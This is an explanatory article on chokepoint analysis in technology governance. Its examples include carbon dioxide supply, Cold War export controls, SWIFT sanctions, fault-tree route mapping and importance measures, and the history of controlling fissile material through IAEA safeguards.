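# Chokepoint analysis in technology governance

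## What a chokepoint is and what the analysis asks

Chokepoint analysis is the search for the step in making a dangerous technology where controlling one input would remove most of the danger. An input is any material, machine, component, service or skill that a production step uses. Planners have applied this reasoning to bombing targets in wartime, to the fissile material that every nuclear weapon needs, to drugs and explosives, and more recently to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The approach is appealing because a government that can supervise a few suppliers has less need to supervise everyone who might misuse what they sell.

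The term "chokepoint" comes from shipping. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, starts with straits and canals such as the Strait of Hormuz, which is 21 miles wide at its narrowest. In 2023 it carried 20 to 21 million barrels of oil a day, about a fifth of world consumption. Wood extends the term to any concentrated point of passage or dependency whose disruption spreads well beyond its own place or sector, but warns against extending it further. A general shortage of skilled workers may hold back a whole economy, but it is a chokepoint only if it occurs at a particular node that a larger system depends on.

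For production, a chokepoint can be defined more narrowly as a step that a few actors can control, that users can hardly replace, and whose input is needed for most routes to an outcome. A route is one complete set of steps for reaching that outcome.

### Carbon dioxide, from gas field to beer tap

Carbon dioxide makes soft drinks fizzy and pushes beer out of kegs. Slaughterhouses use it to stun animals, and hospitals and nuclear power stations need it too. Much of northern Europe's supply is a by-product of making ammonia from natural gas. Fertiliser makers produce the ammonia as a precursor of nitrogen fertiliser, meaning a chemical from which another is made, and sell the carbon dioxide. The fertiliser plant is upstream of the brewery, meaning earlier in the supply chain, and the brewery is downstream of the plant.

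Because carbon dioxide is a by-product, its supply depends on the fertiliser market and very little on demand for beer. Fortune (2018) reported that planned shutdowns at ammonia and bioethanol plants in June 2018 left northern Europe with five producers of carbon dioxide and Britain with one. Reuters' *Britain tells its food industry to prepare for CO2 price shock* (2021) reported that high natural gas prices had closed British plants, and that the government paid their owner, CF Industries, to reopen them while warning food companies that carbon dioxide prices would rise by 400 per cent. Nick Allen, a meat industry representative, complained in Just Food that British food supply was at the mercy of four or five fertiliser companies.

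A few actors control the input, but how hard it is to replace depends on the use. During the 2021 carbon dioxide shortage, The Conversation pointed out that nitrogen can preserve food and stun animals in much the same way. A brewer who wants ordinary carbonation has no such substitute, so carbon dioxide is a stronger chokepoint for fizzy drinks than for packaged meat. Mertens argues more generally in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that one of a firm's products may be a potent chokepoint while buyers can easily replace others. An analyst who looks only at companies or countries will miss these differences.

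People often use "bottleneck" and "single point of failure" as if they meant the same thing as "chokepoint". A bottleneck is a step that limits output. A brewery's filling machine is a bottleneck if it handles fewer bottles than the rest of the line can supply, but the brewery can buy another machine. A single point of failure is a step whose loss stops the system. In 2018, Britain's last working carbon dioxide plant came close to being one for domestic supply, although producers elsewhere in northern Europe could still ship gas.

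Neither term implies that anyone can decide who gets the input. A drought, for example, can reduce traffic through a canal. A chokepoint requires someone who controls access and can turn a customer away even with capacity to spare. *Marea Britanie se pregătește pentru o posibilă penurie de alimente*, published by Mediafax, describes a leaked British government scenario from 2026 that illustrates the difference. The planners considered an 18 per cent fall in carbon dioxide supply and expected less variety on supermarket shelves without major shortages, which is the effect of a limit on output. They also considered two ways of exercising control, which were to supply health care and civil nuclear power first and to compel producers to make more.

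### Know-how and keystone equipment

Much of the peacetime thinking about chokepoints developed around export control laws, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Many of the listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and harmful uses. A computer, for example, can run a payroll or help design a missile. During the Cold War, the United States coordinated its lists with Japan and every NATO ally except Iceland through an informal body called CoCom.

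In 1976 a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, told the US Defense Department that officials were focusing on the wrong exports. The Bucy report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), described a licensing office that received more than two hundred applications a day and gave routine product sales as much attention as deals that taught a foreign factory how to manufacture. The task force thought the deals that transferred know-how deserved more attention. Someone who buys a finished product can use it but seldom learns to make it, since taking it apart rarely reveals how its maker designed and built it. Someone who buys a complete factory with instructors learns to make a whole range of products, and that knowledge can't be taken back.

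The task force ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology, from turnkey factories at the top to trade exhibits at the bottom, and recommended tightly controlling those at the top and releasing most of those at the bottom. It also singled out "keystone" equipment, the machine that completes a process line and allows a factory to use the line fully. If a weapons component needs one unusual machine and everything else on the line is general-purpose, the unusual machine is the keystone. This concept contains most of the modern definition of a chokepoint, and it explains why skills and tools count as inputs alongside materials.

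The report's evidence was expert judgement. Four subcommittees, covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics, separately reached similar rankings, which gives the rankings some support, though the task force itself called such a ranking "obviously arbitrary". Several members also worked for companies that stood to gain from freer product sales. But they asked for stricter control of licences and joint ventures, from which the same companies could earn money.

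### Hubs that can watch and exclude

More than forty years later, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from factories to networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the other users already are. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

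A state with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else, and the second the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

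A state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub's operators. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could require American internet companies to hand over information but lacked the institutions to make them cut other states out of the network. Their theory does not cover ordinary commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure.

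Farrell and Newman call their two cases, SWIFT and the internet, a "plausibility probe", so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works. In *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence*, Gurney, Fu and colleagues (2026) also find that the theory explains where leverage comes from but largely leaves out politics inside the target country and how those politics change once the target reacts.

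### Three purposes, one input

Some people look for chokepoints to reduce a danger to everyone, some to put pressure on a rival, and some to find their own weak points before a rival or an accident exposes them. SWIFT has served all three purposes, and a different policy suits each.

Terrorist finance is one example of a danger to everyone. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT, which was easier because SWIFT kept a duplicate data centre in Virginia. Investigators used the records to trace links between suspects, and the European Commission, which had an interest in the programme, later judged it effective. Anyone using SWIFT's records for this purpose wants every bank to stay connected, because they lose the future records of any bank that leaves.

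Pressure on Iran instead meant cutting its banks off from SWIFT, which about nineteen of them used in 2010. In 2012 the European Union, urged on by Washington, banned financial messaging services to listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring access became a priority for Iran's negotiators in the nuclear talks. The threat of disconnection and the offer to restore access both worked because Iranian banks had no comparable channel.

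Then in 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened sanctions again, this time over European objections. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions from its network. Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, and other European politicians began discussing their own payment channels. It makes sense for a government worried about its own exposure to build a second hub, but if that hub succeeded, investigators would have fewer records and exclusion from SWIFT would be less painful.

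Building in spare capacity also costs money, as it did with Britain's carbon dioxide supply. A bioethanol plant on Teesside, run by Ensus, could supply 250,000 tonnes of the gas a year until cheaper American bioethanol put it out of business in September 2025. The government kept the plant on standby (Department for Business & Trade, *Government safeguards critical UK CO2 supplies with restart of plant*, 2026). When the Iran war disrupted European fertiliser production the following March, the state paid £100 million to run the plant for three months (Reuters, *UK reopens domestic CO2 plant as Iran war threatens supply*, 2026). Kay's *Ensus support extended as wheat questions linger* (2026) reported in July that ministers had extended the support to the end of October.

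The purposes also call for different measurements. American officials who want leverage over China usually look at market share and "foreign availability", which is whether the buyer can get the item from a non-American seller. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas objects that these measures show real power only when the supply chain is linear and the rival needs the final product to reach its goal. If either condition fails, the chokepoint is a "mirage". The same objection applies when the purpose is to reduce danger, because a supplier may hold the entire market for a component that hardly any route to harm requires.

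### The questions, in order

An analyst who wants to reduce a danger starts from the harm, works back through the routes that lead to it, and checks which of them need the controlled input. If an attacker can reach the same outcome by three methods and only one uses the controlled material, the attacker can still use the other two, however strict the control is.

The next step is to estimate the input's risk share, which is the fraction of total expected harm that comes from routes that use the input. Counting routes is not enough, since one may be easy and popular and another nearly impossible.

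The analyst next considers what could replace the thing being controlled. Some replacements are safe substitutes, which serve lawful users without the risk and make a control easier to adopt. Others are workarounds, which weaken the control by letting barred users reach the harmful outcome anyway. Displacement is the fraction of blocked attempts that succeed by another route.

The analyst then asks who can control the input: how many firms make it, which governments have authority over those firms, and whether sellers can tell lawful customers from dangerous ones. The answers determine coverage, which is the fraction of harmful attempts that the control blocks, counting only attempts that rely on the input. Coverage falls when there is leakage, meaning that controlled goods still reach barred users, for instance through smuggling.

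A rough formula ties these together:

fraction of harm removed = risk share × coverage × (1 − displacement)

Suppose an input has a risk share of 80 per cent, a control blocks 90 per cent of the attempts that rely on it, and a quarter of the blocked attempts succeed some other way. The control then removes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54 per cent, of the expected harm. If three quarters of the blocked attempts succeed some other way, it removes only 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that all attempts using the input would do equal harm and that switching routes does not change the harm. The example shows that a control on a high-risk input can remove little of the harm even when it is well enforced.

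The final question is how long a chokepoint will last. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official whose Senate testimony Dallas quotes, thought the United States rarely had a monopoly over a commercial technology or kept one for long. He recommended persuading allies to impose the same controls.

### Denial, delay, cost and information

A control can have four results, and an analyst should say which one to expect. One is denial, which stops an actor from reaching the outcome the control is meant to prevent. Denial is easily confused with withholding an input, which an actor may be able to do without. SWIFT cut Iranian banks off from its network, which did not by itself end Iran's nuclear programme but gave other governments something to trade in negotiations.

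Delay makes the actor reach the outcome later. This was the stated aim of the Bucy report, whose task force wanted to protect "lead time", the interval by which the United States was ahead. The task force called that interval extremely perishable, because a lagging country advances through its own work and also picks up knowledge as it spreads. Some critics cited by Dallas describe later US controls on technologies such as commercial satellites for China as "at best a tool of delay". But delay may be worth a good deal if a defender uses the time to prepare or the actor loses interest.

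A control can also make an outcome more expensive without preventing it. Defense Department studies estimated that the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that export controls denied it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The department had a stake in the controls, so its estimates should be treated with some caution. A superpower could bear such a cost, but a small group facing a proportionate increase might give up, in which case the control would prevent the outcome.

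The remaining result is better information about who is doing what. A licence application names a buyer and a stated use, and a payment record links two accounts, even when the authorities block nothing. The value of this information depends on who reports it. The Bucy task force found that sellers of computers to Communist countries had to report their own customers' violations. Checks on small and medium machines amounted to an occasional visit by the seller's representative. The task force doubted that companies enforced such safeguards rigorously, because a seller who reported a customer stood to lose that customer's business, and the US government could refuse further sales.

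## Mapping production routes and the risk each step carries

To estimate how much harm depends on an input, an analyst first needs to know the ways of causing that harm. A route map lays these out and shows which steps are all required and which are alternatives. For example, flour, yeast and an oven are all required for a baker to make bread. Gas and electric ovens are alternatives, so a baker who loses the gas supply can still use an electric one.

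The analyst works backwards from the outcome, asking at each step what must happen immediately before it. The analyst joins these earlier steps with "and" if all of them are necessary, or with "or" if any one is enough. The analyst stops at things a government could plausibly control, such as a material, a machine or a service. Tracing a machine back to its screws would make the map larger without adding another option for control.

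Take an invented harm that people can cause with some of six inputs, labelled A to F. One way needs only F. Every other way needs A, together with either E or a combination of C and one of two interchangeable parts, B and D. In symbols, the map is:

F or (A and (E or (C and (B or D))))

Multiplying out the alternatives gives four complete routes. Suppose experts have also estimated how much of the total expected harm comes through each.

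| Route | Inputs needed | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B + C | 50% |
| 2 | A + D + C | 30% |
| 3 | A + E | 15% |
| 4 | F | 5% |

Expected harm is each attempt's chance of success multiplied by the damage a success would do, added up over all attempts. A route can therefore account for a large share of expected harm because many people try it or because one success would be very bad.

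### Fault trees and the two meanings of "cut"

Engineers have long used the same kind of diagram, called a fault tree, to find out how a machine can fail. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) sets out the method for staff and contractors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The engineer puts an unwanted event at the top and traces its causes down through "and" and "or" gates to the failures of single components.

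In one example, two pumps send water to a reactor through a single valve. The water stops if the valve sticks shut or if both pumps fail. The valve failure is one "minimal cut set", and the two pump failures together are another. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the top event (here, the loss of water) but would not if any one of them were removed.

When the top event is an attack and the events below it are the attacker's successful steps, each minimal cut set is a complete route to that attack. The invented map has four such routes, one for each row of the table.

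In network theory, "cut" means nearly the opposite. It is a set of links whose removal separates a starting point from a destination, as closing both of an island's bridges would separate it from the mainland. On a route map, it is a set of steps whose removal blocks every route. The handbook calls such a set a "minimal path set", because a reactor engineer who keeps the valve and one pump working has preserved a path to success. Someone who mixes the two vocabularies could mistake a list of ways to cause harm for a list of ways to prevent it, so "blocking set" is a safer name for the preventive kind.

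The invented map has three smallest blocking sets: A with F; C with E and F; and B, D, E and F together. Each contains at least two inputs, so no single control, however strict, can close every route. Closing every route requires controlling F, which is in all three sets but carries only 5 per cent of the harm. A government that wanted only to remove most of the harm could leave F uncontrolled.

### Risk share and importance measures

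An input's risk share is the sum of the shares of the routes in the table that need it. A appears in the first three routes, so its share is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15, or 0.95. The share is 0.80 for C, 0.50 for B, 0.30 for D, 0.15 for E and 0.05 for F. These add up to 2.75 rather than 1 because each route counts towards every input it needs. An analyst therefore can't value a package of controls by adding up shares. For example, A and C together account for 95 per cent of the harm, the same as A alone, because every route that needs C also needs A.

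Reactor engineers have an equivalent measure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines Fussell-Vesely importance as the fraction of calculated risk that disappears when the analyst sets the probability of one event to zero. A related measure, risk reduction worth, is the fall in risk if a component were perfectly reliable, given either as a difference or as a ratio. Let R be the present risk and R₀ the risk that would remain. Then:

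Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R

risk reduction worth, as a ratio = R / R₀

For a route map, the event is "the attacker obtains this input", and R₀ is the harm that would remain if nobody ever obtained it. Fussell-Vesely importance then equals risk share, provided each unit of harm belongs to only one route. Inputs with similar risk shares can still differ widely in risk reduction worth. A and C have shares of 0.95 and 0.80, but their risk reduction worths are 20 (100/5) and 5 (100/20). Perfect control of A would leave a quarter as much harm as perfect control of C.

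The glossary also defines risk achievement worth, the rise in risk if a component were always out of action. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. Chokepoint analysts face the same two decisions. A government needs to know how much harm a new control would remove and how much harm would return if it lifted an old one.

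The fault-tree handbook advises reactor designers to arrange a system so that no single failure can cause the top event. This removes the kind of dependence that someone restricting a dangerous technology hopes to find, and it is one reason a component that contributes only a small share of a reactor's risk can still matter. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the Commission's chairman, some applications rated a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2. Other applications used different thresholds, and the committee called the choice of measure "somewhat arbitrary".

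The committee also warned that components which look insignificant individually may be significant as a group. For example, anyone who can't get B can use D, since the rest of the route is the same, so controlling B alone may achieve little. Controlling both covers the same 80 per cent of the harm as controlling C. Some reactor operators had stopped using importance measures and worked instead from the combinations of equipment that would prevent an accident, which is close to starting from blocking sets. The committee thought this approach might have advantages.

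### Why the most widely needed input may be the wrong one to control

Importance measures describe the effect of a perfect fix in a system that doesn't react to it. When an engineer replaces a faulty relay, the other components keep failing at their usual rates. But a person who can't buy one material may evade the control or look for another material, so the formula for harm removed reduces risk share to account for coverage and displacement.

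Suppose A is an ordinary solvent that thousands of shops sell, while C is a specialised machine that two companies make. A control on A might have a coverage of 0.8 and a displacement of 0.25. For C, coverage might be 0.95 and displacement 0.1. Starting from 100 units of expected harm, the sums are:

- A: 95 units rely on it, the control blocks 76, and 19 of those succeed another way, so the control removes 57.
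- C: 80 units rely on it, the control blocks 76, and 7.6 of those succeed another way, so the control removes 68.4.

The control on C removes about 68 per cent of the harm and the control on A only 57 per cent, although more routes need A. Both controls block 76 units because C's higher coverage exactly offsets its smaller share. The whole difference therefore comes from displacement. To match C, a control on A would need either 96 per cent coverage or 10 per cent displacement.

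An analyst should be suspicious of these displacement figures, because the map alone suggests the reverse. Someone who can't get A has only the F route left, whereas someone who can't get C can still use F or combine A with E. The most natural explanation is that A has a workaround missing from the map, perhaps another solvent that nobody uses while A is on sale. Such a route accounts for no harm before A is controlled and a good deal afterwards. An analyst who maps only the routes people use today will miss it and underestimate displacement.

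If displaced attempts do more or less harm than the original ones, the analyst can multiply displacement by the relative harm of the replacement route. If displaced attempts were half as harmful, the control on A would remove 66.5 per cent of the harm. If they were twice as harmful, it would remove 38 per cent, and if they were more than four times as harmful, it would increase total harm. A control that pushes people from a common method towards a rarer but deadlier one could therefore do more harm than good, even if it reduces the number of successful attempts.

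### Delaying a project whose managers can replan

The formula uses a guessed value for displacement, whereas *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) calculates how an opponent would respond. In its invented case, a medium-sized developing country secretly tries to build a first small batch of nuclear weapons. Another government, the interdictor, can hinder a limited number of the project's tasks, for example through embargoes. The project's managers see what the interdictor has done and reorganise the work to finish as early as possible. They can switch between three ways of enriching uranium and spend extra money to speed up particular tasks.

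The interdictor wants the latest finishing date and the managers want the earliest, so the problem has this form:

maximise, over the tasks the interdictor could hinder, the shortest completion time that the managers can still achieve

As with A and C, the best task to target may not be the one that seems most central. Brown and colleagues show that hindering a task off the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines when a project ends, can delay the project more than hindering a task on it. In a small example, hindering any one of the critical tasks delays the project by two weeks. Another task, off the critical path, has two weeks to spare but would be delayed by six weeks if hindered, which would set the project back by four weeks.

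The full case has about 200 tasks and 600 dependencies, so there are too many combinations to try one by one. Instead, the program chooses a set of tasks to hinder, works out the managers' best reply, and then looks for a better set in light of every reply so far. Each round helps narrow the range that contains the best possible delay. The program stops when the range is narrow enough or after 500 rounds.

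Without interference, the project takes 260 weeks. If the interdictor hinders the two tasks that delay it most and the managers never notice, it takes 356 weeks, or 37 per cent longer. If the managers know everything and replan, it still takes 348 weeks, or 34 per cent longer, so complete secrecy gains the interdictor only eight weeks. Replanning helps the managers so little because every best interdiction plan the program found includes the same type of task, which all three enrichment methods require.

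Hindering more tasks adds less and less delay. With a budget of $380 million, the project took 316 weeks with one task hindered, about 350 with two, at least 352 with three, and at least 368 with four. In the three-task case, the computer program stopped before ruling out a plan that reached 374 weeks. None of these plans prevents the country from building the weapons. In a variant where the country buys its enriched uranium, the project takes 208 weeks undisturbed and 244 with two tasks hindered, so skipping enrichment roughly halves the proportional delay.

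These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates for a real country. The costs are fictitious, each hindered task suffers a fixed delay, and all the hindering takes place before work begins. In the model, the interdictor also has the advantage of learning which enrichment method the managers have chosen before having to act against it. The limit on hindered tasks therefore applies to each method separately, and the interdictor can prepare against all three versions of the shared task while counting only one towards the limit. A government with poorer intelligence would do worse. But a real government could also watch the response and act again later, which the model doesn't allow.

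*Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) later replaced the fixed task durations with random ones and had the two sides compete over the project's expected length.

### Ranking paths for inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, decides where to look using a form of route mapping called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes how analysts identify the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material suitable for a weapon, set technical objectives for the steps along each path, and choose inspection measures to meet them. By the end of 2022, the agency had prepared plans on this basis for 133 states.

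There are many paths because a state might cheat in several ways. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists three things that inspectors must be able to detect in a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at a declared site, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. A map of only the declared sites would miss every path that runs through an undeclared one.

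Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues (2015), in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA’s State-Level Concept*, proposed a formal version of this analysis in which the analyst builds a network of possible steps, searches it for paths, and then makes a strategic assessment. The IAEA has since built its own software. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, describe a tool that applies standard coverage goals to whole paths, turns those goals into performance targets for individual steps, and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection needed to reach those targets.

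"Coverage" has a different meaning here because the IAEA aims to detect attempts, not block them. An inspector who finds one forbidden step may expose the whole path without physically stopping anyone. A step that many paths share is still a good place to look. In its 2014 document, the agency says it will keep inspection effort concentrated on the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle. The analysis produces a work plan for inspectors, with no estimate of the harm the plan removes.

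### Heavy water and the route Germany chose

Maps for a single country are also useful because an input can be a chokepoint for one actor and unimportant to everyone else. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Heavy water, a rare form of water, does this, and so does sufficiently pure graphite. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe's measurements of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons seemed to rule it out, probably because his sample contained impurities. Germany's wartime nuclear project relied on heavy water instead, and its main source was a single plant, Norsk Hydro's at Vemork in occupied Norway.

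Norwegian commandos trained in Britain wrecked the plant's heavy-water equipment in February 1943. American bombers attacked the site that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water towards Germany.

Heavy water had a risk share close to one for the German reactor project alone, but a much lower share across all the routes open to any country. Destroying every heavy-water plant in the world would not have stopped the American project, because Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction with graphite in December 1942, and the United States was also pursuing uranium enrichment, a route to a bomb that needs no reactor.

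The attacks therefore depended on a German decision that the Allies couldn't count on. Some historians explain that decision by emphasising Bothe's mistake, while others argue that German officials learned purer graphite might work but thought it would cost more than Norwegian heavy water. If cost was the reason, losing Vemork made graphite more attractive, and a project with more time and money might have switched to it. It is also hard to say how much the attacks delayed a German bomb, because the army had concluded by early 1942 that one was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war.

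### Missing routes, guessed weights and mixed totals

Even people with a complete wiring diagram overlook routes. In the fault-tree handbook, Vesely and colleagues describe a classroom exercise about a tank that bursts if its pump runs too long. Students most often jump straight from the burst tank to the switch that should sense the pressure, and miss a relay whose failure alone can burst the tank and accounts for 86 per cent of the risk. Someone mapping a secret weapons project has no wiring diagram, and the people running the project may be trying to hide their routes.

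The effect of leaving a route off the map depends on which inputs that route needs. Suppose the invented map lacks a fifth route that adds 25 units of harm to the original 100. If the route needs neither A nor C, the control on C removes about 55 per cent of the new total and the control on A about 46 per cent. Both shares are smaller than the map suggests, but the control on C still removes more. If the route needs A but not C, the control on A removes about 58 per cent, which is more than the control on C. An incomplete map can therefore lead a government to choose the wrong control or to expect too much from the right one.

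The weights can be wrong in the same way. For common crimes an analyst can count cases, but the gravest harms have few or no past cases, so experts have to estimate the weights. In the invented example, controlling C is the better choice as long as its share of the risk is above two thirds, and the experts put it at 80 per cent. If they had underrated the A + E route by 14 percentage points and overrated the two routes that use C by the same total, controlling A would be better. Few panels could estimate the weights that precisely. For reactors, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted expert panels to see how the results change under different assumptions and other methods. The same advice makes sense here, and if the ranking changes easily, the choice should depend more on which input a government can control.

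Expert weights can also cause political trouble. When the IAEA proposed wider use of plans tailored to each state, member governments raised so many questions that its secretariat held six technical meetings in 2014. The IAEA promised uniform processes and equal treatment for states with the same type of agreement. Standard software should make analysts more consistent, but they can still share a mistaken view of which path a state would prefer.

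Totals cause a different problem because they combine actors with very different abilities. In the example, 80 units of harm rely on C. Suppose amateurs account for 60 of these and states for 20, and the control blocks 95 per cent of each group's attempts. It then blocks 57 units from amateurs and 19 from states. If amateurs who lose access to C always give up, all 7.6 displaced units come from states. The displacement rate among states is then 40 per cent, compared with an average of 10 per cent, and the control removes 95 per cent of the amateurs' harm through C but only 57 per cent of the states'. In practice, states would probably also find it easier to evade the control or make the machine themselves, which would widen the gap. An analyst can avoid the problem by drawing a separate map for each kind of actor, with its own weights and displacement estimate.

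## Fissile material, the input every nuclear weapon needs

Every nuclear weapon contains highly enriched uranium (HEU), plutonium or both. These materials are fissile, which means they can sustain the chain reaction behind a nuclear explosion, and neither can be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the proportion of uranium-235. Uranium counts as HEU when that proportion reaches 20 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made in a reactor's uranium fuel and then extracted at a separate chemical plant.

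These plants are large and expensive. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, more than four fifths of the budget went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the fissile material. About 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

Every route to a nuclear weapon on the route map requires fissile material, so its risk share is one. This makes it the standard example of a chokepoint, and people who want governments to control compute often compare compute with uranium. But a country can get fissile material by enriching uranium, producing plutonium, or using material that already exists, and a control on new production does not affect material that already exists.

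### Safe and dangerous activities

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee gave most of the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. After seven weeks, they proposed a plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

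*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* first considers whether there is an input worth controlling. Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Protection would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Thorium can't maintain a chain reaction alone, but a reactor that starts with enough uranium can turn thorium into weapon material. The report therefore treats perfect control of uranium as sufficient in principle, but proposes controlling thorium too, because a country that obtained some uranium illegally could otherwise combine it with thorium and produce dangerous amounts of explosive material.

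The consultants then sorted activities into dangerous and safe ones. An activity was dangerous if it helped solve any of three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making weapons from them. Mining uranium counted as dangerous, even though ore is no use for a bomb without plants to process it. So did enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. An activity was safe if its operators physically couldn't use it to help make a weapon, even if they wanted to and had very little supervision. Small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine easily met this standard.

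Power reactors were a harder case. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would allow them under light supervision if their fuel was "denatured", meaning that it contained an additive that made it unsuitable for explosives and took a major technical effort to remove. The consultants thought that a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, so the reactors were "safe" in the sense that other countries would have a long warning. The safe reactors also depended on dangerous ones to make their fuel, and the dangerous ones would have to produce about half of all atomic power.

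Some of the public thought denaturing was a stronger guarantee than it was, and a group of scientists had to publish a clarification later in 1946. The idea has not lasted for plutonium, since the IAEA now treats almost all separated plutonium as usable in weapons. The consultants had expected such changes. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed", and that an agency deserved confidence only if it had the expertise to keep redrawing it.

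They also doubted that inspectors could police nations competing in atomic energy. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease all useful uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving safe work to countries and companies. This would make inspection easier because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether its owner meant to make reactor fuel or bombs.

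### What became of the proposal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto the penalties in the Security Council, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal to prohibit the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons.

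The technical argument won much more support than the political one. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) accepted that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. The commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko still objected to losing the veto. According to the US Department of Energy's history, the plan was a "dead letter" by early 1947.

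Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The plan also let the United States keep making bombs until a later stage that Washington would help set, while other countries gave up their mines and plants at the start.

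Ore was also a weaker chokepoint than the consultants had hoped. They believed that rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions, which would limit the area that needed watching. During the war the American and British governments had tried to buy up the world's good ore, but Soviet miners turned to poorer deposits in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Since then governments have concentrated on the later steps, where uranium becomes HEU or plutonium, because far fewer places can carry them out.

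### Declarations, inspections and export lists

The system that followed resembles the one the consultants rejected, in which countries run their own plants under international inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Many countries have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

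The rules are looser for countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes their safeguards agreements. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) volunteer facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA checks some of them. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, safeguards apply only to particular items.

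Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA sets goals for how much missing material they should be able to notice and how quickly. The unit is the "significant quantity", which the agency's glossary defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, one significant quantity is currently 8 kilograms of plutonium, HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or less enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These values allow for losses during manufacture and don't correspond to the amount in any particular weapon.

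The time goals depend on how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon components. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month for HEU and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. In many countries with the additional protocol, the agency has enough other information to relax some of these intervals.

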